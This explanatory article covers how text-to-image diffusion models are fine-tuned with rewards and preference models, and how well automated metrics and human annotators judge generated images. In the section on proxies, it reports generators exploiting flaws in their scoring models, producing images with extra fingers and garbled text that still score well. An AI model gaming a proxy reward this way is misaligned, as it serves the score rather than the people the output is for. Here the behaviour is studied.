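# Using models of human preference to fine-tune text-to-image generators

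## Why are image generators fine-tuned after their first training?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Developers train generators in two broad phases. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of captioned images to produce pictures like them. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further, usually on much less data, to change what it tends to produce.

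To fine-tune a generator, someone has to decide what makes a picture better, often by choosing a score that a computer can calculate. The score might come from an automated metric, such as a formula for beauty or for fit to the prompt, or from a preference model, which researchers train on records of the images people chose. The choice matters because a generator trained hard on a score drifts towards whatever raises it, whether or not anybody likes the result.

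### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models learn from damaged pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave a training procedure that later systems adapted. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take an image from the training collection.
2. Pick a noise level at random, from 1 (a faint speckle) to 1,000 (practically nothing but static).
3. Mix that much random noise into the image.
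4. Feed the mixture and the noise level to a neural network, which guesses the noise.
5. Compare the guess with the noise that went in, and adjust the network slightly so that the error shrinks.

With the settings that Ho and colleagues used, picture and noise have about equal weight in the mixture at level 250, and by level 1,000 the picture's weight is below one per cent. Their version had no prompt. A text-to-image model gets the caption as a further input, so it learns what a speckled picture of a mug looks like underneath, as opposed to a speckled picture of a dog. The whole aim of training then fits on one line, given here as in *Is This Loss Informative?* (2023) with small changes of notation:

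$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean training image, $c$ its caption, $t$ the noise level, $\epsilon$ the noise and $x_t$ the mixture of image and noise. The network, with adjustable weights $\theta$, predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$. The formula, called the noise-prediction loss, is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over images, captions, noise draws and noise levels.

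To make a new picture, the program runs the procedure backwards. It starts with pure noise, and the network, given the user's prompt in place of a caption, guesses which part is noise. The program removes a portion of that guess, adds back a little fresh noise and repeats. Ho and colleagues did this 1,000 times per image; faster methods now need far fewer steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that early steps set the overall structure and later steps add fine detail. A mug might first appear as a pale blob on a darker field, with the edge of the handle and the shine on the glaze appearing near the end. Different starting noise gives a different mug for the same prompt.

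Many recent generators use a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity (which way to move a half-noisy image, and how fast) instead of the noise. Lai and colleagues treat the two methods as views of the same process. From here on, "diffusion model" refers to both.

### What the training objective leaves out

The loss in the first training depends only on the training collection and random numbers, so it doesn't take into account what people think of an image. A studio photograph of a mug and a blurry snapshot of the same mug on a messy desk count equally, and the network gets a low error by being accurate on both.

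More training would not remove the flaws a generator learns from its data, because a perfect score on the noise-prediction loss means perfect imitation of that data. Lai and colleagues show that the best possible denoiser predicts the average of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy one, weighted by how common they are in the training data. If a third of the pictures captioned "a mug" are out of focus, a perfectly trained model, sampled faithfully, would produce out-of-focus mugs about a third of the time. Changing what the model imitates requires changing the data or the objective. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) traces much of a generator's image quality to its pretraining data, which typically consists of image-text pairs from the web.

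Developers remove some bad images from their pretraining data, but they have reasons to keep others. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a pretraining collection on the order of billions of images for Krea's image generator. They removed duplicates, AI-generated images and pictures that the captioning models could not describe properly. But they argue that an undesirable image with an accurate caption can still be useful, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like can later be steered away from it. They also distrust automatic quality filters, which may discard a photograph for motion blur that the photographer intended. Pretraining collections therefore contain bad images partly by design, and developers rely on later training to correct for them.

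The noise-prediction loss is derived from likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real images, but a model can improve on likelihood without producing better-looking images. Ho and colleagues trained one model on the simplified loss above and another on the stricter mathematical bound on likelihood, using a standard set of small photographs. The stricter version did slightly better on likelihood (3.70 against 3.75 bits per colour value, where lower is better) but much worse on FID, an automated metric of the distance between generated and real images (13.51 against 3.17, where lower is also better). FID doesn't measure human judgement directly either, but the gap is large. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the information needed to encode an image exactly went into details too fine to see, which helps to explain the mismatch. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training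 Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that likelihood "is not a faithful proxy for visual quality", and add that most people who use diffusion models aren't interested in likelihood.

There is a mismatch in the words, too. Lee and colleagues trained mainly on long, dense captions, while actual users type short and vague prompts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, blame this sort of difference, together with noisy pretraining data, for the familiar failures of generators without fine-tuning:

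- The image leaves out an object, miscounts, or gives an object the wrong colour or position.
- People and animals have extra, missing or distorted limbs.
- The style is one that most people find unattractive.
- The content is violent, sexual or discriminatory although the user did not ask for it.

That list dates from 2023, and the balance of problems has since shifted. Krea (2026) holds that most generators now handle complicated prompts well but are weak on style, defaulting to a polished, safe look. Krea was launching a product built around style at the time, so it had a commercial interest in this claim, but others had already made the same complaint. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes an "AI look" shared by images from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI, which are shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. The announcement of Black Forest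 Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* likewise advertises a generator that avoids the oversaturated version of this look.

Pretraining is probably not the only cause of the AI look. Lee and colleagues found oversaturated colours in early versions of their own model and reduced them by fine-tuning. But they also think many generators converged on a narrow default style because developers kept optimizing for reliability. If they are right, fine-tuning can remove the AI look or help create it, depending on what developers fine-tune for.

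### Fine-tuning, rewards and proxies

Users can avoid some of these failures by writing a better prompt, and Krea's system includes a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. But a prompt can only draw on what captions have taught the generator to connect with words. Black and colleagues give the example of file size. Captions almost never mention it, so no prompt can reliably produce an image that compresses to a small file, and the generator needs further training to do so.

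The simplest kind of fine-tuning keeps the noise-prediction loss but trains on a small set of images the developers admire. *Emu* (2023) reports that a few hundred to a few thousand hand-picked images were enough to make a generator's pictures more appealing without narrowing the range of things it could depict. One explanation for why so little data is enough comes from *Controllable AI* (2026), a general account of training, which describes this stage as drawing out and shaping abilities the model already has from pretraining more than teaching new ones. On that view, the base model (the generator before the fine-tuning in question) can already make a fine photograph of a mug but doesn't do so often enough. Krea released a raw checkpoint of its 2026 model as a starting point for fine-tuning and advises against making images with it.

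Hand-picked images still leave the generator imitating, though now it imitates somebody's selection. It gets no direct information about its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning supplies that. The generator makes images, a scoring program gives each a number, the reward, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Black and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big]$$

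which is the average reward $r$ over prompts $c$ and over the images $x_0$ that the generator itself produces for them. Compared with the noise-prediction loss, two things have changed. The images being judged come from the generator, not from a collection, and the reward can be anything that a computer can calculate for an image and its prompt.

Developers can measure some aims directly, such as file size. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded their generator for small files in one experiment and for large files in another. The number of bytes was the aim itself, so a higher reward always meant that the generator had come closer to it. Developers cannot directly measure beauty, or whether a picture matches what somebody had in mind, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the aim. Examples include aesthetic predictors, preference models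 and CLIPScore, an automated metric of how well image and text agree.

A proxy for human preference can rank a generator's existing images well and still fail as a reward. Training on a reward is a search for high-scoring images, and it can reach kinds of images on which nobody has compared the score with human opinion. Lai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes "only a proxy for human preferences", so training can exploit flaws in the scoring model. Lee and colleagues found that a generator rewarded only for aesthetics and prompt-following could learn to make pictures that looked fine at a glance but contained extra fingers, malformed limbs or garbled lettering. The AI models doing the scoring often missed these faults. Fine-tuning can therefore bring back malformed hands after better data and more training had made them less common. Lee and colleagues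 added a separate reward model for such errors.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

Researchers often call the purpose of fine-tuning "alignment", meaning that the generator's output should agree with what people want. The word covers at least three different things, which can differ greatly.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop needs a picture for a product page and types "a blue mug on a plain background". One of the images the generator returns shows a blue mug in front of an empty grey backdrop, in flat lighting. It has good *prompt fit*, since it contains everything in the request and nothing else. Another shows a steaming blue mug on an oak table, with a rainy window blurred behind it. Strangers asked which picture looks nicer would probably choose this one, so it has more *general appeal*, but it ignores the request for a plain background.

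Another candidate is well lit and has a plain background, so it scores well on both counts. But its mug has a round handle and a glossy glaze, while the mug in the shop has a square handle and a matt glaze. A customer who orders from that picture will receive a different mug. The image lacks *usefulness for the person's purpose*, and nobody could learn this from the prompt or from a poll of strangers. If the flat grey picture has the right handle and shade of blue, it may be the best one for the shop.

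If the owner had typed "square handle, matt glaze", the mistake would have counted against prompt fit. As prompts get longer, prompt fit covers more of what makes a picture useful, but not all of it. Whether the picture helps sell mugs, or leaves room for a price label in a layout the generator has never seen, depends on facts outside both the image and the prompt.

Researchers already separate some of these qualities. Black and colleagues used one reward for aesthetic quality and another for prompt fit. Xu and colleagues had raters score prompt fit, fidelity (roughly, whether the image is well formed) and harmlessness before ranking the images overall. Lee and colleagues combined four rewards: general aesthetics, prompt fit, legible text and freedom from structural errors. None of these schemes measures whether the image served its user's purpose.

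The omission is easy to understand because some of the three qualities are harder to measure than others. Anyone can check prompt fit by comparing the picture with the prompt, which is why Lee and colleagues call it a more concrete signal than aesthetics. Measuring general appeal requires a sample of people, who may well disagree. To measure usefulness, a developer has to ask the shop owner or wait for the sales figures. Fine-tuning needs a very large number of scores, so developers tend to use whichever signals are easy to collect.

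Developers must also choose which signal fine-tuning should follow. They could keep to automated metrics, replace them with preference models, or combine the two, and current work takes several approaches. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) further fine-tunes two leading open generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, on a mixture of rewards. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, agree that pretraining does not capture human preferences, but they doubt that choices between two generated images are the right remedy, because the preferred image may itself be flawed. They train on real photographs paired with deliberately damaged copies. For the shop owner, a good signal would rank the picture of the right mug above the café scene.

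## Do automated metrics agree with human judgement?

Automated metrics agree with people fairly well on narrow factual questions, such as whether a picture contains two dogs, but they are much worse at predicting which of two pictures someone would choose. Research on image generators commonly uses four metrics, which miss different things because they measure different things.

### What the common metrics compute

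The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an older kind of image generator that worked without prompts. A program runs every image through Inception-v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and keeps 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. For each set it then calculates the average of those numbers and their covariance, which records how widely they spread and which of them rise and fall together. The distance between the two summaries is

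$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the average and covariance for the real images, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated images, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. If the network produced only one number per image, the formula would shrink to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Real images with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, set against generated images with 7 and 2, would give 4 + 1 = 5.

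This formula doesn't include the prompt, so a generator could get an excellent FID even if it returned a dog to everyone who asked for a mug and a mug to everyone who asked for a dog. FID also can't score a single picture, because it needs a whole set to estimate an average and a spread.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces, for example with blur, noise and black rectangles, and FID rose steadily with the damage. This is good evidence that FID detects broken images, but little evidence that it can choose between two competent ones. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared its output with COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. More steps improved the images according to ImageReward, the preference model of Xu and colleagues,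 but FID rose, meaning it got worse. Two thirds of the increase lay along a single direction in the space of 2,048 numbers that FID uses to describe images, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The extra steps made the images simpler and so less like COCO's cluttered photographs. A set of clean product shots would presumably score worse for the same reason. Lee and Kim used a preference model to judge which images were better, so their study explains what changes FID but doesn't test it directly against human judgement.

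CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web so that the embedding of an image would lie close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score as

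$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big)$$

where $v$ is the image's embedding, $c$ the text's, and $\cos(c,v)$ the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between 0 and about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the results over a range from 0 to 1. A picture with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.75.

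Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge captions for existing photographs, and researchers later used it to judge generated images. It was good at detecting a wrong object in a caption. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", it scored the true one higher 87.2 per cent of the time. But CLIPScore reduces the whole image to one embedding and the whole sentence to another, which can easily lose details such as number and position. It also has no term for whether the image looks good.

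Aesthetic predictors estimate how attractive people will find an image. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open image datasets, built its first one from 4,000 images that people had rated from 0 to 10 for looks. The predictor multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a second version, LAION used larger collections of ratings, including ratings of 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com. Its developers also tried more complicated models, some with slightly smaller prediction errors, but kept the simple one because in their "subjective view" it produced the most appealing rankings. The predictor therefore reflects the taste of the raters and, to some extent, of the people who built it. It doesn't use the prompt, so its score can't take into account that the shop owner asked for a plain background.

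GenEval, by contrast, checks facts one at a time. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 prompts from simple templates, such as "a photo of three" followed by the name of an object. The prompts cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colour, position, and pairs with a different colour each. Scoring goes as follows:

1. An object detector, which learned from COCO photographs, finds the objects in the image and outlines them.
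2. The program checks that every object in the prompt is there.
3. If the prompt gives a number, the program compares it with the number of objects found.
4. If the prompt gives a position ("left of", "above"), the program compares the centres of the two objects.
5. If the prompt gives a colour, the program cuts out the object, puts it on a grey background and has CLIP pick the best match from a list of colours.
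6. The image passes only if everything is right.

Ghosh and colleagues collected five judgements from online workers for each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the workers 83 per cent of the time, close to the 88 per cent agreement among the workers themselves. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned separately for each task, reached 80 per cent. It was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 points worse on counting. GenEval made errors with overlapping objects, objects with holes in them and clip art, and it does not measure how attractive an image is.

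### Two comparisons from 2023

In 2023, two research groups that had just built preference models tested them and the older metrics against human opinion. Each group found that its own model matched human opinion best.

Xu and colleagues compared six generators of the day, each of which made ten images for each of 100 prompts written by real users. For each prompt, the researchers picked each generator's best image and ranked these images against each other. They then ranked the generators by number of wins and measured how well each metric's ranking correlated with theirs, on a scale from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). ImageReward matched the human ranking exactly, while CLIP similarity scored 0.60 and FID only 0.09. FID placed DALL-E 2 first and Openjourney fifth, whereas the researchers placed Openjourney first and DALL-E 2 third.

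This was a hard test for FID because Xu and colleagues calculated it, as is usual, from images made for COCO captions, while the images they judged were made for users' prompts. ImageReward's correlation fell to 0.77 when they used it to score COCO images. The comparison also covered only six generators, so a random ordering would match the human ranking as well as CLIP did about one time in eight.

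*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) removed the mismatch by using the same 100 COCO captions for the human rankings and the metrics. Friends and colleagues of the researchers ranked nine images per caption. The human win rates had a correlation of 0.917 with those implied by PickScore, the group's own preference model, and −0.900 with those implied by FID, which tended to give better scores to the generators that people liked less.

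The nine generators were three models, each run at three settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that this explains the negative correlation. A higher guidance scale tends to give more vivid pictures, which people usually like but which look less like COCO's amateur photographs. The experiment therefore shows that FID is a bad way to choose a guidance scale, but not that it would rank nine unrelated generators backwards.

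The same paper includes a broader test that gets less attention. Kirstain and colleagues took 14,000 choices that users of their image-generation web app had made between the outputs of 45 combinations of model and guidance scale, and used them to rate each combination, much as chess players are rated from their games. Ratings based on PickScore's preferences correlated with the users' ratings at 0.790. HPS, another preference model, reached 0.670, and CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, reached 0.313. ImageReward, which had a perfect result in its makers' own test, reached 0.492. PickScore was trained on other choices made in the same app, so its lead may partly reflect a better fit to those users and their prompts.

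### Predicting a single choice

A ranking of generators averages over many images, which hides a lot of error. Fine-tuning needs a score for each image, so it matters more whether a metric can tell which of two images a particular person preferred. Kirstain and colleagues tried this on 500 pairs that PickScore had not seen in training:

| Predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8 |
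| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 |
| CLIP-H | 60.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 |
| HPS | 66.7 |
| Human annotators | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

Random guessing gets more than 50 per cent because of the way the test handles ties. Users and predictors could both say that neither image was better. A predictor got one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only one of them called a tie. If 14 of 100 pairs are ties, a predictor that always answers "tie" gets 14 points for those and half a point for each of the other 86, which makes 57. One that picks left or right at random gets only about 50. The aesthetic predictor was no better than random guessing at predicting what these users chose. The two scores are identical, perhaps because the tie threshold that suited the predictor best made it call nearly every pair a tie.

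The human score of 68.0 comes from annotators who hadn't written the prompts, which may explain why it looks low. The users chose the image that came closer to what they had in mind, while the annotators saw only the two images and the users' descriptions, which may have been incomplete. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", by which they mean better than a person who doesn't know the user's intention. Even that claim depends on a gap of 2.5 points, when the sampling error on 500 pairs is close to two. The models also had their tie thresholds tuned on similar data, and the annotators had no such help.

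Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on 6,399 comparisons by trained annotators. CLIP correctly predicted 54.8 per cent of them, the aesthetic predictor 57.4 and ImageReward 65.1. Neither of the two older metrics, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, was far above chance in either test. The aesthetic predictor was more accurate than CLIP here but less accurate in the Pick-a-Pic test, so their order seems to depend on whose choices are being predicted.

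Kirstain and colleagues also tried using the scores to select images, which is closer to what fine-tuning does. They generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and took the highest-scoring image under each metric. Annotators preferred PickScore's top image to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1 per cent of the time, and to a random image from the same 100 82.0 per cent of the time. Choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score was apparently no better than choosing at random.

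### How GenEval fell behind the generators

These results concern generators that are now obsolete, and newer generators have caused a different problem for GenEval. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge the images that eight generators made for GenEval's prompts. They collected 23,226 judgements, three per image, and compared the share of images that people accepted with the share that GenEval passed. Five of the eight show the pattern:

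| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was accurate for the generators that existed when Ghosh and colleagues built it, but by 2025 its scores were up to 17.7 points too low. That maximum error is several times larger than the two- or three-point improvements that papers often announce on this benchmark. GenEval also scored Qwen-Image clearly higher than Gemini, while people rated Gemini very slightly higher.

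Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables mostly appear from above with chairs or people around them. A newer generator can draw a good table on its own, seen from the side, that the detector fails to find. A developer who used GenEval as a reward for such a generator would to some extent be training it to draw tables as they appear in COCO. The human scores show a second problem, saturation. When a language model expanded the prompts first, people accepted at least 94.8 per cent of the images from each of the four newest generators, which leaves almost nothing for GenEval to measure.

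Later work also suggests that GenEval fails correct images. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complicated prompts, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 of its images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. That is an AI model's verdict, in a paper whose method had trailed some rivals on GenEval, but it fits what the human judges found. GenEval can also be too generous. *DynEval* (2026), which introduces a competing evaluator, reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted images that people rate poorly, as one might expect, since it checks only whether the objects are there. GenEval is still in use. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), for example, scores images with the original detector.

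Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 harder prompts. Each combines three to ten elements, and the most complex describe scenes such as seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. According to human judges, the best generator they tested got everything right in only 35.8 per cent of its images. GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language judge, a general AI model that reads images and text. The judge answers one question per element, and the program combines its confidence in the right answers with a geometric mean, so one clear failure lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. With confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

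Metrics that use vision-language judges also drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three such judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore asks the judge one question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Each judge was accurate for generators older than itself and got worse on newer ones. Asking about one element of the prompt at a time reduced the decline, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it may only have delayed it. *DynEval* also reports that GenEval 2's evaluator did markedly worse on three other benchmarks than on its own.

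### Typical images beat correct ones

Newer models might fix drift, but *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) describes a fault that looks harder to fix. One of its prompts describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One image shows a cockroach and gets the branch right, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Only the cockroach image fits the prompt, since both are animals, but a cat is a much more typical animal.

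Roy and colleagues built 45,400 pairs on this plan. Some involve animals, some involve objects such as furniture, vehicles and tableware, and some involve people, where the "typical" image matches a social stereotype. They checked that the two images in a pair were about equally good technically, then compared people and metrics on 900 pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each chose the correct image:

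| Judge | Animals (%) | People (%) | Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |

CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse than random guessing, which would score 50. They must have systematically given the typical image higher scores. Training PickScore on human choices evidently didn't fix this, which matters for anyone hoping to replace automated metrics with preference models.

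Roy and colleagues designed every pair to set typicality against correctness, which most real comparisons don't do, so the figures shouldn't be read as everyday error rates. They also counted equal scores as failures, which may be unfair to a judge like GPT-5 if it often gives both images the same score. Their own evaluator, trained on pairs of the same kind, picked the correct image at least 91 per cent of the time in each category, but it agreed with the human majority only slightly more than chance would predict. Still, a shop whose mug has an unusual handle has some reason to worry about a score that favours typical designs.

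Metrics also miss more ordinary details. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) tested them on prompts and images that differ in one property, such as a red ring finger and a red thumb. Every open-source metric it tested got at least 24 per cent of the body-part cases wrong, and many made errors on negation, as in "a person and no car".

### What automated metrics still do well

Automated metrics are still useful. Hessel and colleagues used CLIPScore to score roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, faster than any panel of annotators could. A fixed metric also always gives the same image the same score, so a developer can compare today's generator with last year's without rehiring the same annotators. FID remains a reasonable way to detect when a training run has started to produce noise or blur.

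Metrics work best on facts that can be counted or pointed to. If the shop owner needs exactly one mug and needs it to be blue, a detector or a vision-language judge can check thousands of candidates and report which requirement each one failed. A single similarity score or a vote between two images doesn't identify the failed requirement. In GenEval 2's tests, the score from element-by-element questions ranked a correct image above an incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time.

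A generator makes a different image from each random start, so its benchmark score can vary between runs even if the metric always gives the same image the same score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that this variation moved its benchmark scores by 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another with one image per prompt, and by about half as much with four. Kamath and colleagues also advise against using closed models such as GPT-4o as judges, because the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it, making old scores impossible to reproduce.

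## How reliable are people's judgements of generated images?

People agree fairly well on whether an image contains what its prompt asked for, but much less well on which of two images is better. In the data Xu and colleagues collected to train ImageReward, pairs of trained annotators chose the same image about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Developers train preference models on judgements like these, and researchers test automated metrics against them, so errors in the judgements carry over into both. How much this matters depends on why people disagree. Careless votes, badly designed questions and real differences of taste all lower agreement, but they need different remedies.

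### Five ways of asking

Suppose several people are judging pictures for the shop owner's prompt, "a blue mug on a plain background". A researcher could ask them in any of these ways:

- **Pairwise choice.** The annotator sees two images and picks one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Nobody has to decide what a score of 4 means. But the answer doesn't record how much better the chosen image is, or why.
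- **Ranking.** The annotator puts several images in order. Ranking nine images settles up to 36 pairs at once, which makes it cheap, but it also leaves out the size of the gaps.
- **Rating.** The annotator gives each image a number, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). Ratings can record that every mug is bad. The trouble is that one person's 3 is another's 4, and a single number has to cover both a perfect background and a warped handle.
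- **Yes-or-no questions.** "Is the mug blue?" is easy to answer, and a "no" identifies the failed requirement. There is no partial credit, though, so a sign with one wrong letter does as badly as a sign full of gibberish.
- **Marking.** The annotator paints over the faulty parts of the image, or ticks the words of the prompt that the image gets wrong. This locates the fault. It doesn't record how serious the fault is, and nobody can paint over a handle that isn't there.

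The way people are asked to judge images can change which generator scores lowest. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected about 100,000 annotations of images from four generators, using ratings, word marking, yes-or-no questions and side-by-side choices. On one of its two prompt sets, a version of Google's Imagen had the lowest average rating, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest average on the yes-or-no questions.

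### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators check 100 images for a blue mug, and each says "yes" to 90 of them. They both say "yes" to 82 images, both say "no" to 2, and differ on 16, so they agree 84 per cent of the time. But if each had chosen 90 images at random to say "yes" to, they would still have agreed on about 82 images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

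Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11, which is close to nothing. If the same 84 per cent had come from choices between a left and a right image, with each side equally popular, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

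Kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement alike, which is too strict for ratings, since 4 and 5 are closer than 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. For numerical ratings, researchers can measure disagreement as the squared difference. Suppose two people give one image 5 and 4, a second 3 and 3, and a third 1 and 2. They give the same number only once, but they clearly agree about which images are good, so $D_o$ is only 0.67 while $D_e$ is 4, and alpha is 0.83.

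Suppose all three images are good, and the ratings are 5 and 4, 4 and 4, and 4 and 5. The gaps between the two people are the same as before, so $D_o$ is still 0.67. But the ratings now hardly vary, so $D_e$ falls to 0.53 and alpha drops to −0.25. The annotators are as careful as they were, but the images differ too little in quality for the ratings to show a consistent pattern. Low agreement on the output of recent generators may have the same cause, since these generators tend to make fewer gross errors.

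Published figures show the same gap between percentage agreement and measures corrected for chance. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark about negation in prompts, 36 annotators checked statements about 600 images, with three annotators per image. They were unanimous on 84.9 per cent of the statements, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.724. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which tests the visual ideas of text-only models, had people choose one image from each of 160 pairs made from those ideas. They were unanimous on only 73.8 per cent of the pairs, but kappa was almost as high, at 0.690. Presumably chance agreement was higher on the statements, as it was for the blue mugs.

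Annotators often agree less when they choose between whole images than when they judge images in other ways. Wiles and colleagues found alphas of 0.66 to 0.82 for word marking, 0.57 to 0.75 for yes-or-no questions, and 0.36 to 0.78 for ratings. Side-by-side choice averaged only 0.45 on one prompt set and 0.49 on the other. They suspected that some prompts are hard to judge because they require knowledge ("A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf") or are vague ("a futuristic sculpture"). Keeping only the prompts on which annotators had agreed in the other formats raised the side-by-side averages to 0.47 and 0.54, so hard prompts explain at most a small part of the disagreement. A more likely reason is that two competent generators often produce images of about equal merit. If so, pairwise choice often presents people with close calls, and the low alphas don't prove that it is a bad format.

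### Trained annotators and people with a wish

Xu and colleagues tried to increase agreement by training their annotators. They worked with a professional annotation company, whose applicants studied a manual and took a test. Those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators were not hired. For each of 8,878 prompts from real users, the annotators flagged problems such as distorted limbs and rated every image from 1 to 7 on prompt fit, fidelity and overall quality. They then sorted the prompt's four to nine images into five slots from best to worst. Each slot held at most two images, so they had to distinguish between images. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. The work took two months and produced 136,892 pairs of compared images.

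The manual also included a rule for when the criteria conflict. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank prompt fit, unless the flaws are slight and the other image clearly fits the prompt worse. So an annotator should normally rank an image of a well-formed mug on an oak table above one of a badly misshapen mug on the plain background that the shop owner asked for. The rule is reasonable, but the researchers chose it, and a model trained on these rankings learns it along with the annotators' own preferences.

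Even with this preparation, agreement was modest. On a separate set of 40 prompts and 778 pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3 per cent of the time and two researchers 71.2 per cent. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, the kappas are about 0.31 and 0.42. The researchers' figure has a spread of 11 points either way, so they may not really agree more often than the annotators do. Researchers agreed more often with the annotators' majority (73.4 per cent) than with single annotators (65.3 per cent), as expected if voting cancels out some individual error. But single annotators matched the majority only 53.9 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

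Kirstain and colleagues did not use a manual. Visitors to their web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image, and the user chose again. By the time the paper was written, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements. In a pilot, the researchers had compared three layouts: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. Two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Allowing ties probably improves agreement because people who must choose between near-equal images have to guess, and their guesses agree only by chance.

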